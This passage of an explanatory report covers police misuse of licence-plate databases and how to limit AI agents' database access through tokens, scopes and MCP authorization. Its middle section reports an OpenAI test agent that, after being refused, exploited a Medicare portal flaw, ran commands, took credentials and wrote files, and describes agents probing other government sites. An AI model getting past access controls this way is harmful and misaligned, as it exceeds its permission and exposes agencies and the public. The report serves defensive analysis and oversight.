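Newer counts have the same problem. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing over plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, listed 197 incidents by early September 2026. These include camera errors and improper data sharing by agencies, so not all of them involve dishonest insiders. An earlier review by the firm found at least 14 cases of romantic interests being stalked, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. By late August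 2026, the firm had found at least 47.

Stalking may not have more than tripled, because better detection also raises the number of known cases. In the spring of 2026, Flock launched Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual searches for a department to review. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes how these audits led to investigations, firings and arrests in Georgia, some of them over searches from 2024 and 2025. Suppose 1,000 officers misuse a system every year and departments catch 2 percent of them. The public hears of 20 cases. If a new tool raises the share to 10 percent, the public hears of 100, even though officers are misusing the system no more than before.

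*Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that 57 of the 170 incidents in the Institute for Justice's database in late August, or about a third, were in Georgia, which has about 3 percent of the US population. Georgia may have worse officers or more cameras, but many of its departments have also run audits, and its state investigators have been arresting people for misusing plate readers. States with no known cases may just have looked less carefully for misuse.

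Flock says that misuse is rare and that its records expose it. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System* (2026) says that more than 6,000 agencies have used its products over more than eight years, and that over 140,000 people now use them each month. A spokesperson told The Marshall Project (2026) that misuse is a small fraction of overall use and that nobody can change the audit logs afterward. Known misuse is rare relative to the number of users. Even if each of the 197 incidents involved a different user, there would be only about one such user for every 700 monthly users. But this rate counts only discovered misuse, so it puts no upper limit on how much has gone undiscovered.

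Flock has a good point about the logs, since investigators used them to reconstruct the searches in many of these cases. But logs only help if someone examines them. In Shively, the searches ended in May, but the audit tool didn't flag them until August. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a deputy searched for his former fiancée's license plate thousands of times over several years, and the sheriff's office fired him only after a reporter asked about the searches.

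Officers often enter reasons for their searches that are too vague to help a reviewer. Lawyers for the Institute for Justice found that three entries, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches in Norfolk over two years. One officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la." A department could estimate how common misuse is by checking a random sample of searches against case files, but this would still miss an officer who had attached a plausible case to a personal search.

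### Would agents lead to more misuse?

AI agents may increase improper searches by people who have permission to use a database. Looking someone up now takes some time and skill, which probably prevents some of these searches. An agent reduces the time and skill needed, and a permission check won't stop the extra searches because it doesn't test the user's motive.

The first premise is weak for simple searches. The Shively officer allegedly searched for two vehicles about 12 times a day during the protection order, and another officer, in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly made more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A plate search took too little effort to stop either of them. Other officers may refrain because they think it is wrong or fear losing their jobs, and an agent doesn't directly change either reason.

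Effort is a bigger barrier when someone has to combine records. Josett allegedly used one database to look up people and another to find their cars, and he had to work out who the rivals were. A person with an agent could ask who an ex-partner is seeing and where the new partner lives. The agent could then find the cars that often park near the ex-partner's home, look up their owners and check the owners' addresses. Skill can also be a barrier, because a jealous officer may not know which databases to combine or how to search for a pattern.

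Whether an agent removes that barrier depends on the product. A product that only summarizes a case file already on the screen adds little to a user's ability to track people. Flock's OS Investigate, which links vehicle scans to personal details, adds much more, and it could save time for a dishonest officer as well as an honest analyst. The gain is smaller for plate searches alone, because existing systems can already alert police when a listed vehicle passes a camera.

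The argument that misuse will become more serious is more convincing than the argument that more people will commit it. Someone who would have looked up an address might now get a full account of a person's movements and friends. It is less clear how many people who would never have searched by hand would start because they could ask an agent in a sentence.

#### Asking for a case number

One response is to require users to enter a reason before they search. Flock introduced an optional case code for searches in July 2025. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, announced that the code would become mandatory for all law enforcement searches by the end of 2026. Agencies can bypass the requirement in an emergency, but the system will flag those searches for review.

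EFF objects that an officer can reuse a real case number for an unauthorized search. This weakness is serious if the software only checks that a case number was entered, but less serious if it compares the request with the case. In Shively, the software could have requested the narcotics case file and searched it for the woman or her vehicles. An agent might do this well even when the file is a set of untidy notes, which would be hard to check with a fixed rule.

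The comparison has drawbacks, however. The agent would have to read case files to police their use, and detectives often have good reason to search for people who aren't in the file yet. Requiring a strict match would block a detective who had just received a new name from a witness, but a dishonest officer could get around a looser match by claiming to have received one.

#### Refusing the search

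The model could also refuse. Refusing should be easiest when a user openly asks it to find an ex-girlfriend. A more careful user will type only the plate number and "narcotics investigation," and the model then has to decide using the same limited information as a permission check.

An AI agent can judge a search better if it has other facts. A protection order that names the officer and the car's owner is a strong reason to stop a search, and so is a shared home address. Ordinary software could check both without a language model. A model might notice less obvious signs, such as a series of requests about one woman's friends that is unrelated to the stated case. But a refusal can also do harm. If the Milton lawyer's account is true, refusing to search for the wife's car could have delayed help in an emergency.

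A fair test of refusal would pair requests for the same record, one with a proper purpose and one without. It would count both the improper searches the model allowed and the proper ones it blocked, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first count alone. The improper requests should include believable lies. Testers would also need to let users rephrase refused requests, and to check whether anyone the agent turns away can still use the older search screen.

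#### Leaving a fuller trail

The third reply is probably the strongest. A traditional log might contain a plate number and the word "stolen." An agent's log can also contain the user's question, and "which nights is her car not at home?" reveals far more about motive than a plate number does. The log can also show how the search moved from a name to a car to a new boyfriend's address. People who know that a supervisor may read their questions might decide not to ask them.

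This advantage disappears if the database records only the agent's service account, or if nobody reads the longer log. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* notes that many of Flock's new safeguards depend on its customers to enforce them. Flock also plans to automatically suspend users whose activity looks abnormal, to stop misuse before it becomes a habit. That could work well against an officer who searches for the same car 12 times a day. It may work less well against an agent, because a single request could return a month of the car's movements before there are any repeated searches to detect.

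## Entry without permission, by people and by agents

The police officers and security guards described so far could open records because of their jobs, whereas an intruder has to get past a control first. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got past a control on an Australian government health website, although nobody had told it to break into anything. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called it the first incident of its kind reported to a government, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026).

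### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, as well as welfare payments and child support. Through these programs it holds information on about 27.5 million people, according to the ANAO, Australia's national auditor. The agency also runs a website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where anyone can look up figures such as total spending.

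*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of what happened. The company was training and evaluating an experimental model by giving it research questions. The model was an internal version without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics.

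The agent first tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, but failed to get past its access controls. It then tried the Medicare portal, where it ran into more blocks. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer." The agent found a flaw in the public reporting page that let it run commands on the server without an account or password. OpenAI says that the agent then searched technical information and source code, still looking for the spending figure.

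The agent retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics (totals for groups of people), and it wrote files to the server. OpenAI and the Australian government both say they have found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. Stone (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the portal had no connection to the systems that hold patient records, which supports this conclusion without relying on OpenAI's word.

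In its first notice to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords and keys). Less than three weeks later it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Gibson's copy of that statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The mistake was serious because an agency that knows an intruder has its credentials should replace them immediately.

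Marles said on September 24 that nothing had compromised the system "in any way" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). That is hard to accept, because an outsider ran commands and wrote files on the server. Albanese's narrower statement, that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network, fits the known facts better.

### From entry to notice

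Some accounts date the entry to June 18 and others to June 19, and both are right. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, puts it at about 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, which was late morning on June 18 in California.

OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare activity for almost eight weeks. After a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI began reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. According to Stone, OpenAI found the activity during this review on August 11. It then waited another month before telling anyone in Australia.

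At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time, the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Stone counts 84 days from entry to notice, but this uses the California date for the entry and the Australian date for the notice. Using either time zone for both dates gives 83 days.

The agency added delays of its own. Staff saw the email during a daily inbox check at 2:12 p.m. on September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing the claim on Monday, September 14, and the next day they confirmed the flaw and alerted the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not ask the company for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that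 summarizes the Guardian's reporting. Albanese told the public on September 24.

OpenAI is responsible for most of the three-month delay, since for nearly all of that time only it could have known. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, faced Australian lawmakers on October 6, and the company admitted that it had handled the matter badly, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports. Faster notification would not have solved everything, though. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from an official inquiry led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, and that they did not suit a new kind of incident with no attacker behind it.

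### Australia's response

On November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It also announced a regulator for AI safety with the power to impose large fines. Stanciuc reports that AI developers would have to report serious incidents quickly, let outside experts test their systems and publish their safety plans. None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The announcement goes further than the review, which recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting."

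The review advises government agencies to reduce old technology in their own systems, limit the number of systems that face the internet, and keep moving toward secure, centralized data environments. A few large systems are easier to defend than many small ones, but the June break-in did little harm partly because the statistics were on a different system from the patient records. A central store would need to keep that separation.

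### Other government websites

OpenAI's review found activity at three more Australian bodies, including the Institute of Health and Welfare. That list may be incomplete, because ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further disclosure on October 2. Transluce, a research group that studies the behavior of AI systems, has found evidence in North America. Its paper *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two failed hacking attempts and many cases of aggressive searching that stopped short of hacking.

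The table separates what the agents reached from what they only tried to reach. The Australian rows are based on OpenAI's statement, and the last two rows are based on Cable and colleagues.

| Website | What the agents reached | Non-public data? | Did they get past a control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, credentials, aggregate statistics | Yes | Yes |
| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting settings, aggregate survey statistics | Unclear | They used an access key that the site had left exposed |
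| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Settings, job logs and website details | Unclear | No; a public crime map supplied the access |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics | Apparently not | No; attempts failed |
| US Department of Education | School statistics | None found | No; the attempt failed |
| Library and Archives Canada | Possibly an index of old divorce records | None found | No; attempts failed |

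In the Education Department case, the agents sent more than 200,000 requests on June 17 to a site with civil rights data on schools. They seem to have been answering a question from a public test of web research, because the requests match it. The question asks which of four states had the most school counselors per student reported as a victim of race-related bullying. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai," and nearly all of those fit the question. The requests included one crude attempt to get around the site's filters. The department said it had seen no impact on its services.

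The Canadian requests concerned divorces between 1905 and 1911. Of 899 requests, 13 looked like attacks. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these to OpenAI, although the tactics resemble those in the cases they do confidently attribute to the company.

They also found agents probing websites of the White House, the Justice and Commerce departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and several states. They found no case in which an agent obtained nonpublic information. Their data comes from a Portuguese web archive and a web-scanning service, so they would have missed any attempt that went through neither.

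DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reports on OpenAI's own disclosure about US agencies. The Census Bureau and the SEC both publish large amounts of data for anyone to download, so "accessed" does not necessarily mean a break-in. The failed attempt to hack the Education Department's site is more worrying than a successful download of census tables.

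According to PM&C, Anthropic has also disclosed incidents outside Australia that are comparable to OpenAI's. PM&C wrote in its review that more are likely.

### Two large breaches by people

These incidents look small next to the worst breaches by human intruders. In the breach that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed in 2015, intruders signed in with a contractor's stolen credentials and took personnel records and background-check files covering about 22 million people. A background-check file can list someone's relatives, debts, past drug use and mental health treatment. The intruders also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which nobody can replace. According to a later report by the House Oversight Committee, they entered in May 2014, and OPM discovered them in April 2015.

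Change Healthcare processes insurance claims for a large share of American hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Andrew Witty, the chief executive of its parent company, told Congress that in February 2024 criminals used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they locked the company's systems and demanded a ransom. The company eventually estimated that the attack affected about 193 million people, more than half the US population.

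Change Healthcare discovered its intruders after nine days and OPM after 11 months, but the difference shows little about how well Change Healthcare watched its systems. The criminals there revealed themselves when they locked the computers, whereas the OPM intruders wanted to stay hidden. Services Australia did worse than either at detection, because it learned of the entry only when OpenAI wrote to it, and a criminal who had found the same flaw would not have notified the agency.

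A second proof of identity at sign-in would have made both human break-ins harder, but it would not have stopped the agent, which never signed in. The remedy there is to find and fix flaws before someone exploits them. Tony Burke, Australia's cybersecurity minister, said that AI has cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Stanciuc. If that is even roughly right, the five days between OpenAI's email and the agency's confirmation of the flaw were far too long.

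### Is it a breach if nobody intended it?

Criminal law usually requires intent. Australia's criminal code makes it an offence to access restricted data if a person intends the access and knows that it is unauthorized. The US hacking law at issue in *Van Buren* also covers only intentional access. Under the Supreme Court's test in that case, the Medicare server was off limits and the agent accessed it anyway. But OpenAI says that nobody at the company intended it to, and a court can't try an AI agent. Albanese said in September that the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

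A company can still be at fault for an accident it could have foreseen. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company wasn't monitoring its tests well enough. One of the Australian recommendations concerns a possible "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Under such laws, prosecutors don't have to prove that a company wanted the crime to happen, and the company can defend itself by showing that it took proper steps to prevent it. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery.

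Whether access breaches privacy law depends less on intent than on the data. The European Union's data protection law, for example, treats both accidental and unlawful access to personal data as breaches. Australia's notification scheme applies when unauthorized access to personal information is likely to cause someone serious harm, and an organization that suspects this has 30 days to assess it. The agent reached totals, not individual records, so on the known facts the scheme did not require Services Australia to notify anyone. Researchers have re-identified people in Medicare data released without names, but that data contained individual histories.

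This is sensible for patients, who would gain little from a letter about a break-in that didn't involve their records. It works less well as a warning system. Australian businesses and government agencies reported 1,113 data breaches in 2024, up from 893 the year before, according to the auditor's report. An intruder could take over a statistics server without adding to that count. The scheme also places the duty on the organization that holds the data, and for 83 days that organization didn't know anything had happened.

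The harm was real but hard to measure. Officials had to verify OpenAI's claim, fix the flaw and bring in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Stone asked how much staff time this took and what other work it delayed, and nobody could tell him. He argues that taxpayers may be paying for part of OpenAI's research, and that companies should be legally required to disclose such incidents.

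It seems best to call the Medicare case a security breach but not a breach of personal data, and to make the developer's duty to report depend on the entry itself. This is because a developer that finds its agent on someone else's server knows that the agent got in, but often can't judge how sensitive the files are. Existing reporting deadlines vary widely. European law generally gives an organization 72 hours to tell the regulator after it learns of a personal data breach. American health organizations have up to 60 days to tell patients, and Change Healthcare began mailing letters to patients about five months after the attack.

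OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies the details, and it concedes that it should have told them sooner what it knew. Although early reports do contain more mistakes, waiting did little to improve accuracy here. The September 10 email came a month after the discovery and, judging by the company's later statement, was still wrong about the credentials.

### Agents that do have permission

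Unlike the agent in the Medicare case, a caseworker's agent would normally run on a released model with its full safeguards, and its owner can limit it to a handful of tools. The behavior may also be rare, since the known incidents came from a review of billions of runs. But nobody can calculate a rate yet, because the count includes only the incidents reviewers have found.

How an agent reacts to a refusal probably does carry over. If least privilege is working, an agent with a valid login will often meet refusals. In the Georgia SNAP renewal, for instance, the gateway might block the prison-match tool. A well-behaved agent would tell the caseworker that it couldn't finish the check. An agent that behaved like the one in June might look for the same fact through a different tool, or use a password it found in a settings file. That would be a smaller step than the one OpenAI's agent took,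 because this agent would already be inside the system.

OpenAI has since added controls that block live internet access. A benefits office can do the same for its agent, but it can't cut the agent off from the database it is supposed to search. It could instead test the agent on a copy of the system filled with invented records. Testers would set tasks that the agent can finish only by getting around a refusal, and count how often it stops and asks for help.

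The office would also need to monitor the agent while it is in use. Ax Sharma, head of research at the company Manifold Security, said that if OpenAI couldn't see its own agent probing an outside system as it happened, other organizations should assume they can't see theirs either without dedicated monitoring (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

The agent in the Medicare case had to break in before it could write files to the server. A benefits agent with permission to add case notes could write something untrue about an applicant without breaking in, and a gateway that checks only permissions would let the note through.

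## Whose authority an agent acts on

A caseworker who asks an agent to check a renewal gives it some of her authority. This is delegated authority, meaning permission that a person or an office gives an agent for a task. A database can enforce the limits of that authority only if each request shows who is asking and through what software, but many requests lack this information.

An agent can use the user's login, its own service account, or a token that names both the user and the agent. A token is a small piece of data, usually signed to prevent tampering, that software presents with each request.

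### Three ways to sign in

If the agent uses the caseworker's login, the database can apply all its existing rules for her, so the agent can't open any file she can't. But the database can't tell her requests from the agent's, so it can't hold the agent to a stricter rule, such as a ban on opening medical evidence. If the agent opens 300 files overnight, the log records that she opened them. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. An office can make it safer by giving the agent a temporary pass in her name that works only for a few minutes or a few kinds of record, but the pass still doesn't identify the agent.

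A service account has roughly the opposite strengths. The database can identify the software, and an administrator can restrict it or switch it off without locking out any staff. But the database can't identify the person asking, and because everyone who uses the agent shares one account, its permissions have to cover whatever the most senior of them might need.

If a token names both the caseworker and the agent, the database can check each one's rights separately and refuse access if either falls short. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the caseworker's representative. The token can show that the agent is working for the caseworker, but not that she wanted this particular file.

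### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its broad access rights at the request of someone with fewer rights. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which could write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked it to save output under the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

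A broad service account puts an agent in the compiler's position. Suppose a mailroom clerk may look up only addresses, but the agent's account may read whole case files. The clerk asks the agent what a neighbor earns. The database confirms that the agent's account may read income, so the clerk gets the figure without anyone stealing a password or hiding an instruction in a document.

It is safer to give the database the clerk's identity, so that it can reject any request beyond the clerk's rights, than to rely on the agent to refuse such requests. The agent's language model can misread a rule or follow instructions in the small print of a pay stub.

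Schneider warns in *Why MCP security is different* that a Model Context Protocol (MCP) request doesn't inherently include the identity of the user who started it. A server with wide privileges then acts for people it can't identify. MCP's authorization rules can provide that identity, but an operator has to adopt them.

### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth is a family of standards for giving software limited access to an account without giving it the password. One of them, RFC 8693, covers token exchange, in which software trades a user's token for a different one that suits a particular job. For the SNAP renewal, the exchange could go like this:

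1. The caseworker signs in, and an authorization server, the software that issues tokens, gives her a token in her name. The token can include an entry called "may_act", which lists the agent as allowed to act for her.
2. The agent sends the server her token and a second token that proves its own identity. It asks for a new token that works only at the benefits database and only for reading income and address.
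3. The server checks both tokens and applies the office's policy on what this agent may do for this caseworker. It can refuse, or it can grant less than the agent requested, in which case it has to state what it granted.
4. The server issues the new token. This names the caseworker as the subject and the agent under "act", short for actor, along with the permitted destination, the permitted data and an expiry time.
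5. The agent presents the new token to the database, which checks all of those entries before it runs the query.

The new token can be very short-lived. In Jones and colleagues' main example, it expires after 60 seconds, which limits how long a thief could use a stolen copy. A gateway can also make the exchange on the agent's behalf, trading a token valid at the gateway for one valid at the database.

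The standard leaves the most useful parts optional. The agent doesn't have to send its own token, and if it doesn't, the new token names only the user, which is impersonation again. The 60-second example works this way. An office could therefore use token exchange and still have a log with no mention of an agent. The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one.

An agent can also ask for more access than it needs by combining requests. A request that lists several databases and several permissions counts as a request for every permission at every database. If an agent needs to read wages in one system and write notes in another, and asks for both together, it is also asking to write to the wage system. Two separate exchanges avoid this.

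### One patient and one kind of data

Health records have the best-developed vocabulary for saying what a token allows. SMART on FHIR is HL7's set of rules for connecting apps to health records through OAuth. It describes permissions in short strings called scopes, such as this one:

`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

The word "patient" limits the app to one person. "Observation" is the FHIR resource that holds measurements and test results, and "rs" means the app may read and search but not change anything. The last part limits the observations to laboratory results. An app with only this scope can't open the same patient's allergy records or see anyone else's blood tests.

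HL7's *Scopes and Launch Context*, an earlier draft of the rules, explains that the server identifies the patient separately from the scope. If a doctor opens the app from patient 123's chart, the server sends that patient's ID with the token and limits every "patient" scope to that chart. The model therefore can't widen its access by asking for patient 124.

Changing the first word of the scope undoes this. A "user" scope covers everything the signed-in doctor may see, which in a large hospital could be hundreds of thousands of charts. A "system" scope covers whatever the hospital has approved for the software itself, with no doctor involved. For an agent that answers questions about one patient, "patient" is plainly the right choice, though "user" is more convenient for a developer who doesn't want to reconnect each time the doctor changes charts.

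Scopes can also grant broader access than they appear to. The laboratory category covers both cholesterol tests and HIV tests. An app that needs to add blood pressure readings gets permission to add other observations too. A wildcard covers every kind of resource, including kinds the hospital adds later, such as genetic data in the HL7 draft's example. User approval doesn't always limit this access, since users often pick "select all" when an app offers it, according to HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities*. The guide therefore places much of the responsibility on developers, who should request only what the app needs.

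### Four files and two fields

These controls are most useful together. The overlap rule lets an agent read only data that the user's rights, the agent's rights and the task all cover.

In the Georgia household example, suppose the caseworker may open 40,000 people's files, each with 60 fields. The state has approved the agent product to read only income and address, and the task concerns four people. These three limits overlap on two fields in each of four files, or eight pieces of information.

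The table compares this with the other arrangements, assuming also that the state holds a million files and that its service account can access all of them.

| How the agent signs in | Files it can reach | Fields in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's login | 40,000 | 60 | 2,400,000 |
| Service account | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| Token naming both | 40,000 | 2 | 80,000 |
| Token naming both, limited to the task | 4 | 2 | 8 |

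Naming both parties makes a real difference, but limiting the token to the task cuts the remaining access by a factor of 10,000. Existing systems are better at naming the parties than at limiting the token to the task. SMART on openEHR's *Scopes*, part of a specification for another kind of health record system, requires the platform to check each requested scope against the app's registration, the access policy and the user's permissions. Greenway Health's *Authorization Scopes*, a guide from a records vendor, describes an app that can't retrieve every patient in a practice because its user isn't allowed to. Neither check depends on the user's current task. The SMART rule that ties a scope to the open chart is probably the closest thing to a task limit in wide use.

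The overlap can also be too small for the job. If the father's file still belonged to an office in another county, the agent could read only three of the four files. The two approved fields also leave out immigration status, which some renewals require. In either case, the agent should report what it couldn't check and leave that part to the caseworker.

#### Turning a request into a limit

Software needs a description of the task before it can limit an agent to that task. Zhu and Wang built a layer, described in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), that reads the user's request and writes a short-lived certificate of what the request justifies. A request to summarize this month's records would justify reading them but not exporting them, so the layer hides the export tool from the model and blocks the call if the model tries it anyway. The certificate can only narrow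 the agent's existing permissions. It is based on the user's own message and never on attachments, so text in an attached pay stub can't extend it to another household's records.

In tests on made-up tasks with reference certificates, a combined measure of excess access fell from 1 to 0. Zhu and Wang then ran 306 trials with real language models. No unsafe action went through, but the layer wrongly accepted requests at a rate of 9 to 27 percent. All of these requests ended as drafts that nobody carried out. A stricter version eliminated the wrong acceptances but blocked a lot of legitimate work.

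These results are encouraging for a prototype, and they show that the hard part is writing an accurate certificate. A benefits office can do this more easily because most of its work arrives as cases. It can take the four names from the list of renewals due, so no model has to interpret the caseworker's message. This also helps if the caseworker is dishonest. If she typed a former partner's name, a certificate based on her message would treat his case as part of the task, but one based on the renewal list would include him only if his renewal was due.

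### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), whose current version dates from July 28, makes authorization optional. Servers that offer it over the web should use OAuth, while a server running on the same computer as the agent should take its credentials from that computer's settings. In practice, those credentials can be a stored key that everyone on the machine shares, which is effectively a service account.

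Where the web rules apply, each token must name the server it is for, and the server must reject any token that doesn't name it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the server from forwarding the agent's token to the database behind it, so the server needs a separate token for the database. One reason, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, is that if the token is forwarded, the database's log may show the request as coming from the wrong source.

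The rules don't require the separate token to name the user. A server could check the caseworker's token and then call the database with a service account. It would comply with the protocol and still be a confused deputy. Token exchange would prevent this, but an agency has to require it in its own contract or design.

The security guide also describes a confused deputy problem that occurs when a consent screen is skipped. Some MCP servers connect many agents to an outside service under one shared identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may store a cookie in the browser and stop asking for consent. An attacker can then register a malicious agent with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access as that user. To prevent this, the MCP server has to get the user's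 approval for each agent separately.

The protocol specifies how an agent should respond to a refusal. A server that refuses a request should state which permission is missing. An agent working for a user should then request that permission from the authorization server, and give up after a few attempts. For the blocked prison-match tool, this would refer the decision to someone with the authority to make it. The drawback is that permissions accumulate over a long session, because the agent should request its earlier permissions along with each new one to avoid losing them. Starting a new token for each household would limit this accumulation.

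Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the July version of MCP and says none introduces a fundamentally new concept. This mostly helps agencies because their identity staff already know OAuth, but it also means the protocol has inherited OAuth's optional parts.

### NIST's agent identity project

NIST has asked most of the right questions about delegation. In their February 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues ask how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to tie its identity to that of the human who approves its work. They are considering OAuth for permissions and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running software an identity it can prove. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with a working example built in NIST's laboratory.

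That guide doesn't exist yet. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November 10 talk by one of the draft's authors, reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as a future project. The project will start with agents that an organization runs on its own systems and leave untrusted outside agents for later, so at first it will cover a caseworker's agent but not an applicant's.

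### Harder cases

#### A nightly job

An office may want an agent to go through renewals at 2 a.m., when no caseworker is signed in. HL7's *Backend Services* covers similar unattended software in health care, such as a service that monitors incoming lab results and sends alerts. The hospital approves the software's access in advance, and the software proves its identity with a cryptographic key. Its access tokens should last no more than five minutes. That limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but the job can still run all night by requesting new ones.

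When a job runs without a user, the overlap rule is missing one of its parts. An office could run the job under a supervisor's name, but then the log would falsely show her opening hundreds of files overnight. It would be more honest to record the office as the authority and limit the agent's access to the cases on its work list. If 150 households are due for renewal, the scheduler could issue one token for each, and the agent could not reach any other household's records. Anything that needs judgment would wait for a caseworker in the morning.

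#### An agent that hires another agent

A renewal agent might pass a scanned letter to a second agent that specializes in reading documents. RFC 8693 can record this handoff by nesting each earlier "act" entry inside the next one. The earlier entries are for information only, and the database must base its decision on the user and the agent currently acting.

This rule allows data to leak. Suppose the renewal agent may read only income and address, the document agent may also read medical evidence, and the caseworker may read everything. When the document agent requests a diagnosis, the database returns it because the token names the caseworker and the document agent, who are both allowed to see it. The document agent then passes the diagnosis back to the renewal agent, which isn't. The authorization server can prevent this by giving each new token no more access than the one it replaces,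 which the standard permits but doesn't require.

If the second agent belongs to another company, the two companies may describe the agents' roles differently. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal to the body that maintains OAuth, McGuinness (2026) says existing standards leave companies to rely on their own conventions. Under the proposal, every token would separately identify which software is registered, who authorized the action and who is carrying it out. The proposal is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. The US health IT office also describes delegation as "still evolving". Until delegation practices are settled, an agency has good reason to keep outside agents away from its databases and send them only the document they need to read.

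#### A user who loses access

If the caseworker's office suspends her at 10:42 while her agent is working through a list, a 60-second token will stop working by 10:43, but an hour-long token issued at 10:41 could keep working until 11:41. The agent might also hold a refresh token, which lets it get new tokens after the old ones expire. Some refresh tokens work even when the user is offline. They suit long tasks but are dangerous if nobody cancels them.

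Token exchange doesn't solve this on its own. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a single event, so canceling the caseworker's original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens issued from it. The authorization server has to check her status at every exchange, and the agent has to exchange tokens often enough for those checks to catch a change. Oracle's *Authorization Framework* presents such frequent checks as a benefit of tokens. The database can also check with the server that a token is still valid, a step called introspection, which HL7's guide requires US health record servers to support.

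Short-lived tokens add some traffic and will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. That seems acceptable for police and benefits records, given that the Costa Mesa officer allegedly searched again six months after going on leave. When its access ends, the agent should stop reading immediately. If it has half-finished a change to someone's benefits, a supervisor should decide whether to complete or undo it.

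#### An agent for the person in the file

An applicant may have her own agent, as people who connect their hospital records to ChatGPT already do. The overlap rule still applies. She has a right to see nearly everything in her own file and nothing in the other 39,999 files, so her rights do little to protect her from an agent that reads too much of her own file. That protection has to come from the agent's scope and the task. An agent that checks when her renewal is due doesn't need her medical evidence, even though she could read it herself.

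Household files complicate this because they describe several people. A father may be entitled to see his own income and the family's benefit amount, but the same case file could hold the new address of a former partner who left him after violence. The office has to separate those entries before it gives his agent access, just as it should before it shows him the file in person. An agent increases the risk because it can request every field it is allowed to see in a second or two, and he may give it permission by pressing "select all".

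## Access-control models: which records may be opened

Limiting an agent to the records its user may open gives little protection if the user may open too many, as when a hospital lets every nurse read every chart. Most organizations set staff access rules in one of three ways, or a mixture of them.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. A new nurse becomes a "ward nurse" in the system on her first day and gets everything that comes with the role. A sample rule is: *a ward nurse may read clinical notes, including psychiatric notes.*

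Attribute-based access control compares facts about the user, the record and the circumstances at the moment of the request. For example: *a nurse may read a patient's notes if she is on shift and works on the patient's current ward.*

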